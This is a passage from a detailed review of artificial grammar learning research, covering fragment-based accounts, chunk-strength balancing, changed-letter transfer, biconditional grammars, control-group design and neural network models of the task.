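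Perruchet and Pacteau suggest that people may start with pairs and gradually build larger chunks, but also allow that people may draw analogies with remembered strings or deliberately search for rules. Boucher and Dienes (2003), in *Two ways of learning associations*, review later evidence that supports gradual growth. They conclude that pairs make up a large part of what people learn, and that people become sensitive to longer sequences as they see more examples.

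### Predicting judgements from pair recognition

In the third experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau tested whether people were aware of the pairs they knew. After studying the 20 strings, 58 students rated all 25 possible pairs of the five letters on a six-point scale, from certain that a pair had not appeared to certain that it had. They gave pairs from the strings an average rating of 4.4 and the other pairs 3.3. Among the absent pairs, doubled letters such as XX averaged only 2.3, while the rest averaged 3.7. This may partly explain why a string like VXXV is easy to reject.

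The researchers then used the ratings to simulate the classification test. They assumed that each student would reject any string containing a pair he or she had not recognised, meaning a pair rated 1 or 2. If this rule rejected fewer than a quarter of the strings, they also counted pairs rated 3 as unrecognised.

| Test strings | Simulated difference score | Actual difference score |
|---|---|---|
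| Standard test, without illegal first letters | 18.9 | 17.2 |
| Second experiment, allowed strings and illegal pairs only | 18.5 | 19.6 |

The simulated scores came close to the real ones in both cases. However, one group of students rated the pairs and another judged the strings, so the match is between group averages. It leaves open whether a particular person rejects the strings that contain pairs he or she doesn't recognise. People can also recognise a pair without consciously remembering it. Perruchet and Pacteau acknowledge that a feeling of familiarity may contribute to recognition, in which case their test would overstate what people consciously know.

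### Replies from Reber and Mathews

Arthur Reber and Robert Mathews, another psychologist who studied artificial grammars, published comments on these experiments in 1990. Perruchet and Pacteau summarise and answer the objections in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* (1991).

Reber objected that participants had studied all the strings together in a printed booklet, which would encourage them to test hypotheses deliberately. Perruchet and Pacteau replied that Reber had sometimes presented strings together himself, and that Dulany and colleagues had found no difference between presenting them together and separately. Reber also objected that they had chosen the simulation's cutoff to make the results fit. They had adjusted the cutoff, but to match the proportion of strings that people rejected, not people's accuracy. The close match in accuracy was not guaranteed,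 because a simulation can reject the right number of strings but the wrong ones.

Reber's broader complaint was that Perruchet and Pacteau gave consciousness priority over unconscious processes, which are older in evolution and survive brain injury better. Perruchet and Pacteau did not dispute the importance of unconscious processes, only the claim that people abstract rules unconsciously.

Mathews argued that the results might not generalise, because people learn more when they study a more complex grammar for longer. Perruchet and Pacteau accepted this, but noted that even then people mostly learn valid pairs and triples of letters and where they occur. Mathews considered such knowledge abstract. He counted a rule as abstract if it picks out more than one string, and the rule that a string may begin with CVC does so. Perruchet and Pacteau also wanted evidence of a process of abstraction.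 Someone may know the fragment CVC simply because they never combined the letters of the string into a whole, rather than because they analysed many strings and extracted what those strings had in common.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a rule. A list of legal pairs is a simple finite-state grammar, with one state for each letter, so a person who has learned the list has in a formal sense learned rules. But they are the wrong rules, because they allow the ungrammatical string VRXV. Knowing which strings a learner accepts is more useful for predicting how it will treat new ones than knowing whether its knowledge counts as abstract.

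Mathews's best evidence came from changed-letter tests, in which people still score above chance even though the familiar letter pairs are gone. Perruchet and Pacteau conceded that this takes some abstraction. They questioned whether the abstraction was unconscious, because people could be deliberately working out during the test how the new letters correspond to the old ones.

### Fragments and the effect of similarity

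People in Vokey and Brooks's experiments preferred strings that were close to a particular training string, and proponents of the fragment account still had to explain why. Perruchet (1994) argued that people did so without retrieving that string. A test string that closely resembles a training string also shares more pairs and triples with it.

The four strings that McAndrews and Moscovitch built from VXRRR illustrate his point. VXRRM and VXRRX each share three of their four pairs with VXRRR, while VXTVX shares two and VXTVM shares one. A person who had forgotten VXRRR as a whole but remembered some of its pairs would therefore tend to prefer the two close strings.

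Perruchet explained the effect of grammaticality in the same way. Allowed test strings share more fragments with the training strings than forbidden ones do, so partial memory for fragments would produce both effects. This would also explain why McAndrews and Moscovitch's participants treated allowed and forbidden strings differently even when both were one letter away from a string they recognised. The forbidden letter may have created a fragment they had never seen.

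Perruchet's argument shows that the crossed design can't detect memory for whole strings, because changing fewer letters generally leaves more fragments intact. It doesn't rule out such memory. Vokey and Brooks (1994), in *Fragmentary knowledge and the processing-specific control of structural sensitivity*, replied that Perruchet could not dismiss abstraction altogether without also rejecting the results of changed-letter tests.

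## Test strings redesigned to rule out fragments and similarity, 1989 to 2005

Vokey and Brooks's strings could not settle their dispute with Perruchet, because the test strings that were more similar to training strings also shared more fragments with them. In 1994 the psychologists Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire modelled new strings on Vokey and Brooks's, but made the pairs and triples in the close strings no more common than those in the far ones. With these strings, people no longer preferred the close ones, so much of what had looked like memory for whole strings was probably memory for fragments.

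The allowed strings in that experiment still contained more common fragments than the forbidden ones, so it couldn't show whether the rules mattered. Knowlton and Squire removed that difference too in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information* (1996). Other psychologists changed the letters between training and test, wrote rules that link distant letters, or added control groups.

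### Balancing the fragments

To balance fragments, Knowlton and Squire used chunk strength, averaging the training counts of a string's triples as well as its pairs. The string XXVXJ has four pairs and three triples. If $n$ is the number of times a fragment occurred in training, the string's chunk strength is

$$\frac{n(XX)+n(XV)+n(VX)+n(XJ)+n(XXV)+n(XVX)+n(VXJ)}{7} = 10.4$$

The test string VX has only one fragment, so its chunk strength of 12.0 is simply the number of times VX occurred.

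In the standard materials, adding triples lowers the averages for MTTV and VRXV to 4.8 and 7.8, so the forbidden string, VRXV, still looks more familiar.

Knowlton and Squire wrote 32 test strings, half of them allowed by the grammar and half forbidden. Each half contained eight strings of high chunk strength and eight of low. Chunk strength averaged 7.2 for the allowed strings and 7.0 for the forbidden ones, so a learner guided only by chunk strength would accept both kinds about equally often.

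Eleven patients with amnesia and 18 people without it took part. They saw 23 training strings for three seconds each and wrote each one down from memory, with up to three attempts, then went through the whole list again. Five minutes later, the researchers told them that the strings followed complicated rules and asked them to judge by gut feeling whether the new strings did too. The table shows how often participants accepted each kind of new string.

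| Test strings | People without amnesia | Patients with amnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, high chunk strength | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Allowed, low chunk strength | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Forbidden, high chunk strength | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Forbidden, low chunk strength | 28.1% | 30.7% |
| All allowed | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| All forbidden | 41.5% | 43.8% |

People without amnesia accepted allowed strings 22 percentage points more often than forbidden ones, although both had almost the same average chunk strength. They also accepted strings with high chunk strength more often than those with low chunk strength (59.7% versus 45.3%). Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn something about both the rules and how common the fragments are.

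Chunk strength made almost no difference to how often people accepted allowed strings, but a very large difference for forbidden ones. Knowlton and Squire suggest that whether a string follows the rules may therefore be the dominant factor. The same figures can also be read as weaker evidence for rule learning. Among strings of high chunk strength, people without amnesia accepted allowed strings only 9.7 points more often than forbidden ones, compared with 34.4 points among strings of low chunk strength. Most of the apparent effect of the rules came from eight forbidden strings that people found very easy to reject.

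### What the average hides

The fragments of a string can have a high average frequency in training even if one of them never appears. The pairs and triples in MMVRX, a forbidden string from the standard test, average 5.7 occurrences in the standard training strings, compared with 4.8 for MTTV. But the pair MM never occurs in training, so a learner that rejects any string with an unfamiliar pair will reject MMVRX and accept MTTV. Matching strings on average fragment frequency therefore doesn't prevent a learner from telling them apart using only a list of familiar pairs.

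Knowlton and Squire recognised this difficulty and divided their forbidden strings by the kind of error. Some contained a fragment that the grammar never produces, while others contained only legal fragments, at least one of them in the wrong place. People without amnesia accepted them at these rates:

| Forbidden strings | Legal fragment in the wrong place | Illegal fragment |
|---|---|---|
| High chunk strength | 60.0% | 42.6% |
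| Low chunk strength | 41.7% | 25.0% |

The kind of error and the chunk strength both mattered, and neither accounted for the other's effect. The most important figure in the table for rule learning is the 60.0% acceptance rate for strings like VRXV, only slightly below the 64.6% for allowed strings of similar chunk strength. Knowlton and Squire report no test of that difference, and fewer than eight strings contributed to the 60.0%, so it is a weak basis for denying that people learn rules. Still, most of the advantage for allowed strings disappears when the test comes closest to removing fragment cues.

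The researchers also concede that they didn't control for fragments longer than three letters, or for the possibility that some letter groups stand out more than others. An experimenter could add further measures, such as how often each fragment opened or closed a training string. With the standard grammar, however, balancing can't rule out fragments completely, because Petersson and colleagues' proof implies that every forbidden string contains an illegal triple if boundaries count as symbols.

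### What patients with amnesia remember

Knowlton and Squire included patients with amnesia, whose brain damage impaired their memory for facts and events, to find out whether people use fragments consciously. In earlier experiments, such patients had classified new strings normally but were poor at recognising the training strings. This result is weak evidence of unconscious learning if people classify by fragments, because the patients might have remembered the fragments well.

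In a second experiment, nine of the patients and 12 people without amnesia studied 23 strings and then looked at 46 pairs and triples, half of which had occurred in those strings. The people without amnesia judged 67.4% of the fragments correctly and the patients 57.7%, which was only marginally better than chance. In the classification experiment, people without amnesia scored 61.0% and the patients 59.4%, as calculated from the percentages in the first table. People without amnesia therefore outscored the patients by about ten points in recognising fragments, but by less than two points in classifying strings.

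This result counts against Perruchet and Pacteau's claim that people classify strings by consciously remembered pairs, though it fits their claim that people use pairs. The evidence is not clear-cut, because the patients did recognise some fragments. In a third experiment, the patients also classified strings about three points less accurately than people without amnesia, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Knowlton and Squire suspect that the patients were confusing the new grammars with those from earlier sessions.

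### The same grammar in new letters

The third experiment was a changed-letter test, the kind of evidence that Vokey and Brooks had used against Perruchet.

Reber introduced the idea in 1969 with a memory task. Participants memorised one list of grammatical strings after another and got better with each. They did just as well when the next lists used different letters but the same grammar, and worse when the grammar changed. In 1989 Mathews and his colleagues found a similar result when participants judged new strings. These participants had first done several hundred training trials over four weeks, which might have given them time to form abstract knowledge that people in a normal experiment would lack.

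Knowlton and Squire used their usual short training. Nine patients with amnesia and 14 people without it learned four grammars in separate sessions. The test strings used the same letters as the training strings for two grammars and new letters for the other two. The researchers warned participants when the letters were about to change.

| Learners and grammars | Same letters | New letters |
|---|---|---|
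| Without amnesia, first two grammars | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| Without amnesia, last two grammars | 65.5% | 60.7% |
| With amnesia, first two grammars | 57.2% | 54.6% |
| With amnesia, last two grammars | 60.9% | 57.3% |

Every score was reliably above 50%. Both groups did better when the test strings used the same letters as the training strings, which suggests that only part of what they had learned was tied to the letters. Knowlton and Squire think the rest may consist of rules about repetition, for instance that one doubled letter can't follow another.

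These scores are close to what untrained people have sometimes scored. Redington and Chater cite one untrained group that scored as high as 60%, and Knowlton and Squire did not test an untrained group. Better-controlled experiments suggest that transfer is real but small. In 1995, Altmann, Dienes and Goode trained people on letter strings and tested them on sequences of musical tones from the same grammar. The trained people scored 56%, while untrained people scored 49%. Transfer from tones to letters was weaker, with trained people scoring 54% and untrained people 50%.

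Even real transfer may require very little knowledge. No allowed string in the standard materials begins with a doubled letter, but four of the 25 forbidden ones do. A learner who rejected those four and accepted the rest would classify 29 of the 50 strings (58%) correctly. This rule works with any set of letters, and the learner could easily state it.

### Matching a new string to an old one

In 1991, Brooks and Vokey explained transfer without appealing to rules, proposing that people compare the pattern of a test string with that of a training string they remember. MTVVVM and BDCCCB share no letters, but in both, the first letter is repeated at the end and the third letter occurs three times in a row. A person who remembers MTVVVM can notice the resemblance and accept BDCCCB without having learned anything general from the training strings.

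Brooks and Vokey changed the letters between training and test, and independently varied whether a test string followed the grammar and whether its pattern was close to that of a particular training string. Both made people more likely to accept the string. At least some of the transfer to new letters therefore came from similarity in pattern to individual training strings.

Knowlton and Squire doubt that people ordinarily transfer what they have learned by drawing deliberate analogies with strings they remember. Brooks and Vokey's participants probably remembered whole strings unusually well, because they studied only 16, saw each one four times, and kept looking at it until they were confident that they could recall it. Patients with amnesia would find it hard to draw such analogies because they can't recall the strings, yet they transferred nearly as well as other people. Knowlton and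 Squire allow that analogies of some other kind may still contribute.

A test string can be new and still have the same pattern as a training string, so "held out" can also have a stricter meaning, that the pattern is new too. One of Redington and Chater's computer models stores only complete training strings, and accepts a test string if consistently replacing its letters can turn it into one of those. The model scored 100% on the strings from one experiment that Whittlesea and Dorken published in 1993. That is possible only if every allowed test string had the same pattern as some training string and no forbidden string did. A learner could therefore have scored perfectly by recall, even though the letters were different. An experimenter who changes the letters should compare the patterns of the training and test strings as well as the strings themselves.

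### How fragments can transfer

Redington and Chater mainly argue that fragments can support transfer as well. Their models store pairs or triples of letters from the training strings, without abstracting from them during training. At test, a model searches for a translation of the new letters into the old ones that makes every fragment familiar. Each new letter must stand for one old letter throughout the string, and no two new letters may stand for the same old one. If such a translation exists, the model classifies the string as grammatical.

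Suppose a model's training strings contained only the letter pairs VX and XV. The model accepts BFBF because replacing B with V and F with X gives VXVX, which contains only those pairs. It has no rule against doubled letters, and rejects BFFB only because FF would have to translate to a doubled letter, which never appeared in training.

When the same translation applies to the whole test, a learner can also work it out gradually. Redington and Chater give an example with the standard materials, where training strings always begin with MT, MV or VX. If the first three test strings are JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ, J must be M, because it starts two strings and has a different letter after it each time. B is V, because it can both follow an opening J and start a string. F follows the opening B, so it is X. D is the other letter that can follow an opening J, so it is T. That leaves H, which must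 be R. A string that began with an illegal pair could mislead the learner, but few test strings do, and later ones would reveal the mistake.

The models don't build up a translation in this way. They search for a new one for each string, which makes the task harder. Redington and Chater ran them on the actual strings from several published experiments. One was by St. John and Shanks, who showed people two strings at a time and asked which followed the rules. If $a$ is the proportion of allowed strings that a model finds good and $b$ the proportion of forbidden ones, its expected score on that test is

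$$\frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

A model that accepts every string or rejects every string scores 50%. The table compares the models with people on tests that used new letters. In the comparisons with Brooks and Vokey and with Altmann and colleagues, the models accepted exactly half the strings, choosing at random when necessary.

| Who or what judged the strings | Brooks and Vokey | Altmann and colleagues | St. John and Shanks |
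|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 55% | 59% |
| Model with pairs | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Model with triples | 62% | 53% | 68% |
| Model with triples, including string boundaries | 67% | 66% | 72% |
| Model with whole strings | 52% | 48% | 48% |

Pairs are almost useless here because, once a model has stored a reasonable variety of them, nearly any string can be translated in some way, forbidden or not. Triples are more restrictive, and a model that also stores which triples begin and end a string does better than people in all three experiments. The failure of the pair model fits Gomez and Schvaneveldt's 1994 finding that people who had studied whole strings could transfer to new letters, while people who had studied only isolated pairs could not. That finding rules out pairs as the basis for transfer, but not longer fragments.

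Redington and Chater call these toy models because they are not meant to describe what people do. The models remember every fragment perfectly and can try all 120 ways of matching five letters to five others, which would be hard for a person with only a few seconds per string. A person using a similar method would do worse because they would forget some fragments or stop searching early. Human scores in the fifties are therefore what one would expect if people used this kind of method, or if they had learned a few rules about repetition.

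The experiments therefore leave open when the abstraction happens. Learners with abstract rules extract the pattern during training, while those with fragments store letters and work out the pattern only during the test, when they need it. Changed-letter scores alone can't distinguish the two, because the stored letters also contain the information about the pattern. Redington and Chater suggest looking for signs of abstraction in tasks that give people no reason to perform it, such as asking whether they have seen a string before, without telling them that any rules exist.

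### Rules that no short fragment contains

Knowlton and Squire tried to balance the fragments across grammatical and ungrammatical test strings. Changed-letter tests disguise the fragments by writing the test strings in new letters. In a biconditional grammar, short fragments don't reveal whether a string is grammatical, because the rules connect letters that are never close together.

Suppose strings have eight letters, and the rules pair D with F, G with L, and K with X. Wherever one member of a pair appears in the first half, the other must appear four places later. A string that begins DGKL must therefore continue FLXG. The learner can't tell whether the last letter is right by looking at its neighbours. DGKLFLXD is forbidden because the L in fourth place requires a G at the end, but the fragments XD and LXD both occur in allowed strings.

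With six letters, the first half can take 6⁴, or 1,296, forms, and each form fixes the second half. No rule connects any two places within a run of four, so the letters there can be chosen freely, and every possible run of four letters occurs at every position in exactly one allowed string. Knowing which pairs, triples or runs of four are legal, and where, therefore does not help a learner. The shortest run that can reveal a violation has five letters, whereas three are enough in the standard grammar.

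This argument applies to the complete set of allowed strings. A training list contains only some of them, so some fragments will be more common than others by chance, and a learner may prefer them. An experimenter still has to make sure these fragments are equally common in the allowed and forbidden test strings.

Similarity between whole strings also works differently in this grammar, because changing one letter in the first half of an allowed string means changing its partner as well to keep the string legal. Two different allowed strings therefore differ in at least two places, while a forbidden string may differ from a training string in only one. In the example, DGKLFLXD is closer to DGKLFLXG than any new allowed string can be, so a learner that judged by the nearest training string would get it wrong. Experimenters can make new allowed strings and forbidden strings equally close to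 the training strings by writing forbidden strings with two wrong letters.

### Memorising strings or searching for the rules

Mathews and his colleagues used a biconditional grammar in the last experiment of their 1989 paper to compare two ways of studying the same strings. In the Match task, participants held a string in memory and then picked it out from several alternatives, so they had no need to look for rules. In the Edit task, they marked the letters they thought were wrong in a string containing errors and then saw the correct version, which encouraged them to form and check hypotheses about the rules. The Edit group learned to recognise allowed strings, while the Match group learned little or nothing about the rules. Shanks, Johnstone and Staggs found a similar difference with this kind of grammar in 1997.

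If people abstract rules automatically while they memorise strings, as Reber proposed, the Match group should have learned at least some of these rules. Unconscious learning may work only for rules about neighbouring letters, as a defender of Reber could argue, but people who know only fragments can appear to have learned exactly those rules.

A low score also does not show what the Match group had learned instead. Johnstone and Shanks investigated this in *Similarity Effects in Artificial Grammar Learning* with two experiments that used the same grammar and tasks. The first varied how closely a whole test string resembled a training string, independently of whether the grammar allowed it. The second did the same with the similarity of pairs and triples.

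The people who had memorised strings accepted allowed and forbidden ones about equally often in both experiments. Familiar fragments influenced their judgements, but resemblance to a whole training string did not. They were therefore using what they remembered, but it didn't help them with this grammar. The people who had tested hypotheses distinguished allowed from forbidden strings in both experiments, and neither familiar fragments nor resemblance to a whole training string affected their judgements.

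This is better evidence of rule learning than a high score on the standard test, because Johnstone and Shanks tested directly for the alternatives and found no sign of them. However, it is evidence of explicit deduction, while the dispute was about rules that people learn without trying. Johnstone and Shanks conclude that whether people classify by rules or by similarity depends on what the training task requires them to do.

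The Edit task gave people information about mistakes as well as a reason to search for rules, so either or both could explain the difference between the groups. A learner who sees only allowed strings gets no information about mistakes.

### What people prefer before any training

All three changes to the test strings concern what a learner picks up during training. A learner may also have preferences before training starts, and a language model pretrained on a great deal of text certainly does. If those preferences happen to favour allowed strings, the learner can score above 50% without learning anything from the experiment.

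Redington and Chater suggested that untrained people who score above chance might be learning during the test, or might find something about the allowed strings appealing from the start. In *The Use of Control Groups in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Rolf Reber and Perruchet collected the scores of 16 untrained groups, which ranged from 45% to 60% and averaged 50.4%. They favour the second explanation because the average should be clearly above 50% if untrained people generally learned during the test. The average doesn't rule out some learning in particular experiments, but learning wouldn't explain why some groups scored below chance.

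In their own first experiment, 30 students studied 20 strings for five minutes and another 30 studied nothing. Both groups judged 40 new strings. The researchers had matched the allowed and forbidden strings for chunk strength, including at their beginnings and ends, and for similarity to the training strings.

The untrained students judged the strings quite systematically. They preferred strings with fewer different letters and disliked strings with a doubled letter. They also showed some preference for strings in which a pair of letters recurred or the first and last letters were the same. By these criteria, the forbidden string KZQZQ is more attractive than the allowed string KXXZQ, because it has three different letters instead of four, contains the pair ZQ twice, and has no doubled letter.

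Most of these are preferences for simple and regular strings, so the dislike of doubled letters is surprising. Rolf Reber and Perruchet suggest that people were reasoning about the experimenter. The instructions had said that the regularity would be hard to find, and a doubled letter would have seemed too obvious to be the answer.

Half the students judged strings made of letters that are rare in French. In this half, the untrained group scored 44.6% and the trained group 55.6%, a difference of 11 percentage points. Training could have produced 5.4 of those points just by making people abandon the preferences that had misled the untrained group, which would have raised their score to the 50% expected from guessing.

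### Choosing a control group

Training the control group on random strings creates a different problem, though it seems a natural solution. In their second experiment, Rolf Reber and Perruchet compared four groups totalling 91 students.

| What participants studied | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8% |
| Random strings | 59.2% |
| Scrambled versions of the grammatical strings | 53.9% |
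| Grammatical strings | 55.3% |

The students who had studied grammatical strings did reliably better than those who had studied nothing, but no better than either group that had studied disordered strings. The random group had the highest score. An experimenter would have concluded that people had learned the grammar if the only control group was the one that had studied nothing, and that they hadn't if it was either of the others.

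The researchers found no convincing reason why random strings should help. One of these strings was also an allowed test string, but leaving it out made almost no difference. They suspect that studying any strings narrows the features people consider relevant. Of the three control groups, the old preferences were weakest in the group given scrambled versions, which contained each letter as often as the grammatical strings did. This makes scrambled strings the better choice for a control group, although a single experiment is weak evidence.

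Redington and Chater recommend a crossover design, which doesn't depend on finding a neutral training list. It uses two grammars, A and B. One group studies strings from A and the other strings from B, then both judge the same mixture of new strings from the two grammars. What counts as allowed for one group counts as forbidden for the other. Suppose that, whatever they have studied, people accept A strings $p$ percentage points more often than B strings, and that training adds $t$ points in favour of whichever grammar they did study. The advantage for the studied grammar is then $t + p$ in the first group and $t - p$ in the second. The average of the two is

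$$\frac{(t + p) + (t - p)}{2} = t$$

so the preference cancels out. This requires the preference to be equally strong in both groups, which is easier to believe when both have had the same kind of training than when one has had none. Redington and Chater would also add an untrained group, to find out how easily people can tell the two grammars apart anyway.

A drawback of this design is that it is hard to find two grammars whose strings differ by only one letter, as allowed and forbidden strings usually do. Strings from different grammars tend to differ in many ways at once, so people can often tell them apart by their fragments. The crossover therefore shows that training had an effect, but provides little evidence of what people learned.

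Redington and Chater also recommend giving each participant a different random division of the allowed strings into training and test strings, which takes almost no extra effort. Most experimenters give all their participants the same training and test strings, often the standard ones, so a result might depend on a peculiarity of one list, such as the familiar abbreviation MTV. When the division varies between participants, an accident in one list can't produce the result for the whole group.

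The four changes deal with different explanations, and an experimenter can combine them. None of them prevents a learner from working out the rules deliberately.

| Change to the test | Does it exclude familiar fragments? | Does it exclude similar whole strings? | Does it exclude earlier preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chunk strength | Partly: unseen, misplaced or longer fragments can still give the answer | No, unless the experimenter balances similarity too | No |
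| New letters at test | No, if the learner can translate the letters | No, if a training string has a similar pattern | No |
| Biconditional grammar | Yes, up to four letters, if the test strings are balanced for fragments | Yes, if allowed and forbidden strings are equally close to the training strings | No |
| Crossover of two grammars | No | No | Yes, if both groups share the preferences |

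## Neural networks take the test, 1989 to 2020

Psychologists who argued for unconscious rule learning often reasoned by elimination that people classified new strings well and nothing simpler than rules seemed able to explain it. Neural networks made it possible to check this. A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by weighted connections, and it learns by adjusting the weights, without anyone writing the grammar into it. If a network classifies new strings as well as people do, then good classification doesn't require rules that the learner could state, though people may still do it in a different way.

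### Predicting the next letter

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a type of network that Jeffrey Elman had introduced the year before. This simple recurrent network reads a string one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. Between its input and output is a layer of hidden units. After each letter, the program copies the activity of the hidden units and feeds the copy back in with the next letter. If $x_t$ is the current letter, $h_t$ the activity of the hidden units and $y_t$ the prediction, then

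$$h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f(Vh_t)$$

where $W$, $U$ and $V$ are the weights and $f$ squashes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends in turn on $h_{t-2}$, the hidden units can carry traces of much earlier letters. After each prediction, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The network needs this memory because the same letter can lead to different states. In TXXVV, a string from one of Reber's grammars, S or X can follow the first X, but only T or V can follow the second.

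Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings generated at random from this grammar. They counted a string as accepted if the network predicted every letter in it. The network classified 70,000 random strings without error, only 0.3% of which were grammatical. It also made correct predictions throughout grammatical strings of more than 100 letters.

Most of the grammatical test strings were probably not new. The program chose between two arrows with equal probability at each state, so a particular 12-letter string had a 1 in 4,096 chance of being generated and would appear about 15 times in 60,000 strings. Shorter strings would appear more often, and about 95% of the program's strings have 12 letters or fewer. The strings of more than 100 letters were certainly new, because no training string was longer than 30. But a list of legal triples would do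 as well as the network even on these, as with the standard grammar, because the last two letters (counting the start of the string as one) always determine what can come next.

The same three researchers ran a stricter test in *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991). Its first author is David Servan-Schreiber, not the Emile Servan-Schreiber who worked on competitive chunking. The grammar allows 43 strings of three to eight letters. The researchers trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 of these and tested it on the other 22. Of its 165 predictions, ten included a wrong letter, ten missed a possible one, and the other 145 (88%) were fully correct. The task was harder than learning the grammar alone because the eight-letter limit also restricts which letters can come next.

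The researchers also tracked how a network's predictions changed during training. Early on, the predictions were best explained by which letters tend to follow the current one. Later the last two letters explained them best, then the last three, and eventually the last five or six. Boucher and Dienes describe a similar gradual growth of fragments in people.

### When the first letter determines the last

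A list of triples doesn't help predict a string's last letter if that letter depends on the first. Cleeremans and colleagues built a grammar with this dependency by placing the same small grammar between two matching letters, so that a string beginning with T or P had to end with the same letter. After 2.4 million letters of training, a network with 15 hidden units still predicted both endings equally, whatever the first letter was.

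The training procedure causes this difficulty. In the middle of the string, the correct predictions are the same whether the string began with T or P, so training pushes the hidden units towards the same activity in both cases. This erases the trace of the first letter before the network can use it.

The network did much better when the researchers made some middle sections slightly more common after T and others more common after P, so that the first letter helped with prediction throughout the string. On test strings without this bias, the network predicted the correct ending 66.9% of the time and the wrong one 11.3% of the time, and made no clear prediction in the remaining 21.8%. Its accuracy fell to chance when seven letters separated the first from the last.

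Networks could learn some long-distance dependencies. In their 1991 paper, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues shortened the middle section by removing its loops and trained a network on 900,000 strings. It predicted the correct ending 75% of the time after unbiased training and 100% of the time after biased training. In a simpler problem, with only Ss between the matching letters, the training required grew exponentially with the number of Ss. Success on Reber's grammar is therefore a poor guide to how such a network would do on a biconditional grammar.

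### Finding the same strings difficult

A network could match people's overall score while making different mistakes, so Dienes compared models with people string by string, using the answers of 132 people to the 50 standard test strings. People were fairly consistent about which strings were difficult. Difficulty rankings from two laboratories correlated at .68 for allowed strings and .59 for forbidden ones.

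Some of his models stored the 20 training strings and judged a new string by its similarity to all of them. The others were networks without hidden units. These had a unit for each letter in each position and learned to predict each unit's activity from the activity of other units. They accepted a string if their predictions matched it closely.

Dienes compared two ways of adjusting the weights. The Hebb rule strengthens the connection between units that are active together. The delta rule changes a weight only if the prediction was wrong:

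$$\Delta w_{ij} = r\,(a_i - o_i)\,a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the actual activity of unit $i$, $o_i$ the predicted activity, $a_j$ the activity of the unit used to predict it, and $r$ the learning rate. A letter therefore gains little weight if other letters already predict the same thing. Some networks used only earlier letters to predict each letter, while others used letters on both sides.

The table shows how well the models predicted people's order of difficulty. It leaves out models that could not reach human accuracy. The delta-rule figures are for networks trained until their weights settled.

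| Model | Correlation for allowed strings | Correlation for forbidden strings |
|---|---|---|
| Stored strings | −.14 to −.08 | .17 to .43 |
| Hebb rule | −.26 to −.19 | .44 to .54 |
| Delta rule, earlier letters only | −.17 to .02 | .12 to .34 |
| Delta rule, letters on both sides | .56 to .69 | .38 to .53 |

Only the delta-rule networks that used letters on both sides predicted which allowed strings people would find difficult. This result counts against the instance models that Dienes tried, but we can conclude little from it about simple recurrent networks, which he did not test.

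Dienes also worked out that the successful networks had learned to treat combinations of training strings as perfectly grammatical. For instance, subtracting MTV from MTVRX leaves RX in the fourth and fifth positions. Adding RX to VXM gives VXMRX, which a network trained on single letters could accept even though the grammar forbids it.

Networks that also had units for letter pairs avoided this mistake, because no combination of training strings contains an illegal pair. Thirteen of the 25 allowed test strings were such combinations, and none of the forbidden ones were. People also found these strings easy, and 11 of the 13 were among the 13 allowed strings they classified best. Dienes's coding gave the pair networks some help, since each legal pair in each position had its own unit but the illegal ones were grouped together. However, the single-letter networks predicted difficulty about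 as well without this help.

### Infants and new syllables

Dienes acknowledged that his networks could not handle changed letters because they had learned nothing about the new ones. The same limitation became central to a dispute about infants. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (1999) and three colleagues played infants about two minutes of synthesised speech. Some infants heard only three-syllable sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard only ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences of both kinds made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The researchers measured how long the infants looked towards the source of each sentence.

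| Experiment (16 infants each) | Familiar pattern | Unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ABA or ABB | 6.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| ABA or ABB, with speech sounds controlled | 5.6 seconds | 7.35 seconds |
| AAB or ABB | 6.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

The second experiment ruled out the possibility that infants had learned a sequence of speech features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. In the third, both patterns contained a doubled syllable, so infants couldn't tell them apart by its presence alone. In all, 46 of the 48 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

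Marcus and his colleagues reported that a simple recurrent network could not recognise a familiar pattern in new syllables. If each syllable has its own input unit, training never changes the connections from the units for syllables that haven't occurred, so the network has no basis for treating "wo fe wo" differently from "wo fe fe". The researchers concluded that infants learn rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They attributed the network's failure to the lack of an explicit way to represent variables in popular kinds of neural network, not to neural networks in general.

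McClelland and Plaut replied that the findings didn't bear on whether infants learn abstract rules, because statistical learning could explain them in several ways. Infants could also have recognised "wo fe wo" by its resemblance to "ga ti ga", the kind of pattern matching that Brooks and Vokey proposed for adults tested with changed letters.

### Networks that could handle new syllables

Other researchers soon built networks to reproduce the infants' behaviour. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) lists ten such networks. Some had a built-in repetition detector, while others differed in how they represented syllables or in what they had learned beforehand.

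The most direct challenge came from Altmann and Dienes (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*. They added a layer between the input and hidden units of a simple recurrent network. After training the network on one pattern, they froze its main part but let the connections from the new syllables to the added layer keep changing during the test. The network could then learn how new syllables corresponded to old ones without labels showing which sentences were grammatical. They trained and tested 16 networks on the sentences used with the infants, and the networks' predictions were reliably more accurate for the familiar pattern.

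In a response published with their comment, Marcus conceded that he and his colleagues had misunderstood an earlier version of this model. But he objected that the networks succeeded only under one way of reading their output. If he took the most active unit as the prediction, they alternated between the two patterns. He also objected that they needed several passes through each test sentence and an outside mechanism to freeze some of the weights.

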